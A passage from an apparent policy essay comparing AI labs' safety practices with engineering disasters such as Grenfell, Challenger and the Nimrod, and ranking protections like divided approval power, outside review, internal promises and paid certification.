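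The comparison is more worrying because AI capabilities change. A bridge usually loses safety margin only when its owner removes or neglects something, but a lab can lose margin while keeping every test and safeguard, because the next model can do more damage. In the worked example of a structure with a 0.3% chance of failure, adding 40 units to the average load raises that chance to about 5%, just as cutting 40 units of strength does. A lab that keeps its evaluation budget flat may therefore be reducing its safety margin without any document recording the cut.

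The organisational parallels are closer than the technical ones. At a lab, the leaders who pay for the tests also decide whether to release the model. The Nimrod's project leader had the same conflict on a smaller scale, because he was responsible for both the savings and the engineering standards. An outside reviewer can reduce the problem, but the labs currently decide what most reviewers see.

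Competition probably makes the pressure stronger for AI labs, which set their release dates with rivals in mind. The RAF did not cut its inspectors to keep up with a competitor, and Grenfell's landlord would not have lost tenants by waiting a month. Rasmussen thought that companies must work at the edge of accepted practice to succeed in a competitive market, and that this risks crossing the safe limit.

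He also observed that rules change more slowly than technology. Regulators in the United States typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety requirements, which is longer than commercial chatbots have existed. One answer was to give employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards and leave the details to each company. New York took a similar approach with a ban on unreasonably risky releases, which it dropped from its RAISE Act.

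### Which protections have the best evidence

Divided approval power has the strongest record. Since 1963 the US Navy has lost no submarine that met the full requirements of its safety programme, and its managers cannot approve their own waivers. One programme's success is limited evidence, but NASA's experience without such a division adds support. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission called for a safety office with its own money and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. Vaughan reports that NASA set up the office without that authority and left the space centres' safety staff dependent on the activities they checked; the same kind of failure then happened again.

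Formal power to reject a design protects people only if the person who holds it is competent and willing to refuse. At Grenfell, building control could have rejected the cladding but did not.

The law required the Pentagon to complete the Osprey's evaluation before full production, so officials had the evidence when they decided whether to proceed. But the Pentagon's statutory test office could not have blocked production, and its staff cuts in 2025 show that a legal mandate does not guarantee the people needed to carry it out.

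The case for outside peer review rests largely on what it might have prevented. An outside board could have questioned the Corps' single floodwall test, but nobody knows whether it would have. At Tacoma an outsider raised a doubt and then dropped it. The best direct evidence is recent and comes from AI. METR corrected the public understanding of Anthropic's monitoring, and preparing records for METR led the company to find a break-in it had missed. Outside review has produced useful information, but it has not yet stopped a release.

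Internal promises and paid certifiers have the weakest support, and the evidence doesn't clearly rank one above the other. A company can rewrite an internal promise just when keeping it becomes expensive. OpenAI's own release standard did stop GPT-6.1 Astra, a product its leaders could have sold, but Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and OpenAI reportedly fell short of its promise of computing power for safety research.

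No certifier stopped anything dangerous in these cases, and at Grenfell a misleading certificate gave several people a reason to stop checking whether the panels were safe. The comparison is unfair to certifiers, because when one rejects a dangerous product, no disaster follows to draw attention to the case. Certification may also be easier to fix. A rule requiring manufacturers to disclose every test would have exposed the bad results for Grenfell's panels, even if the manufacturer still paid for certification.
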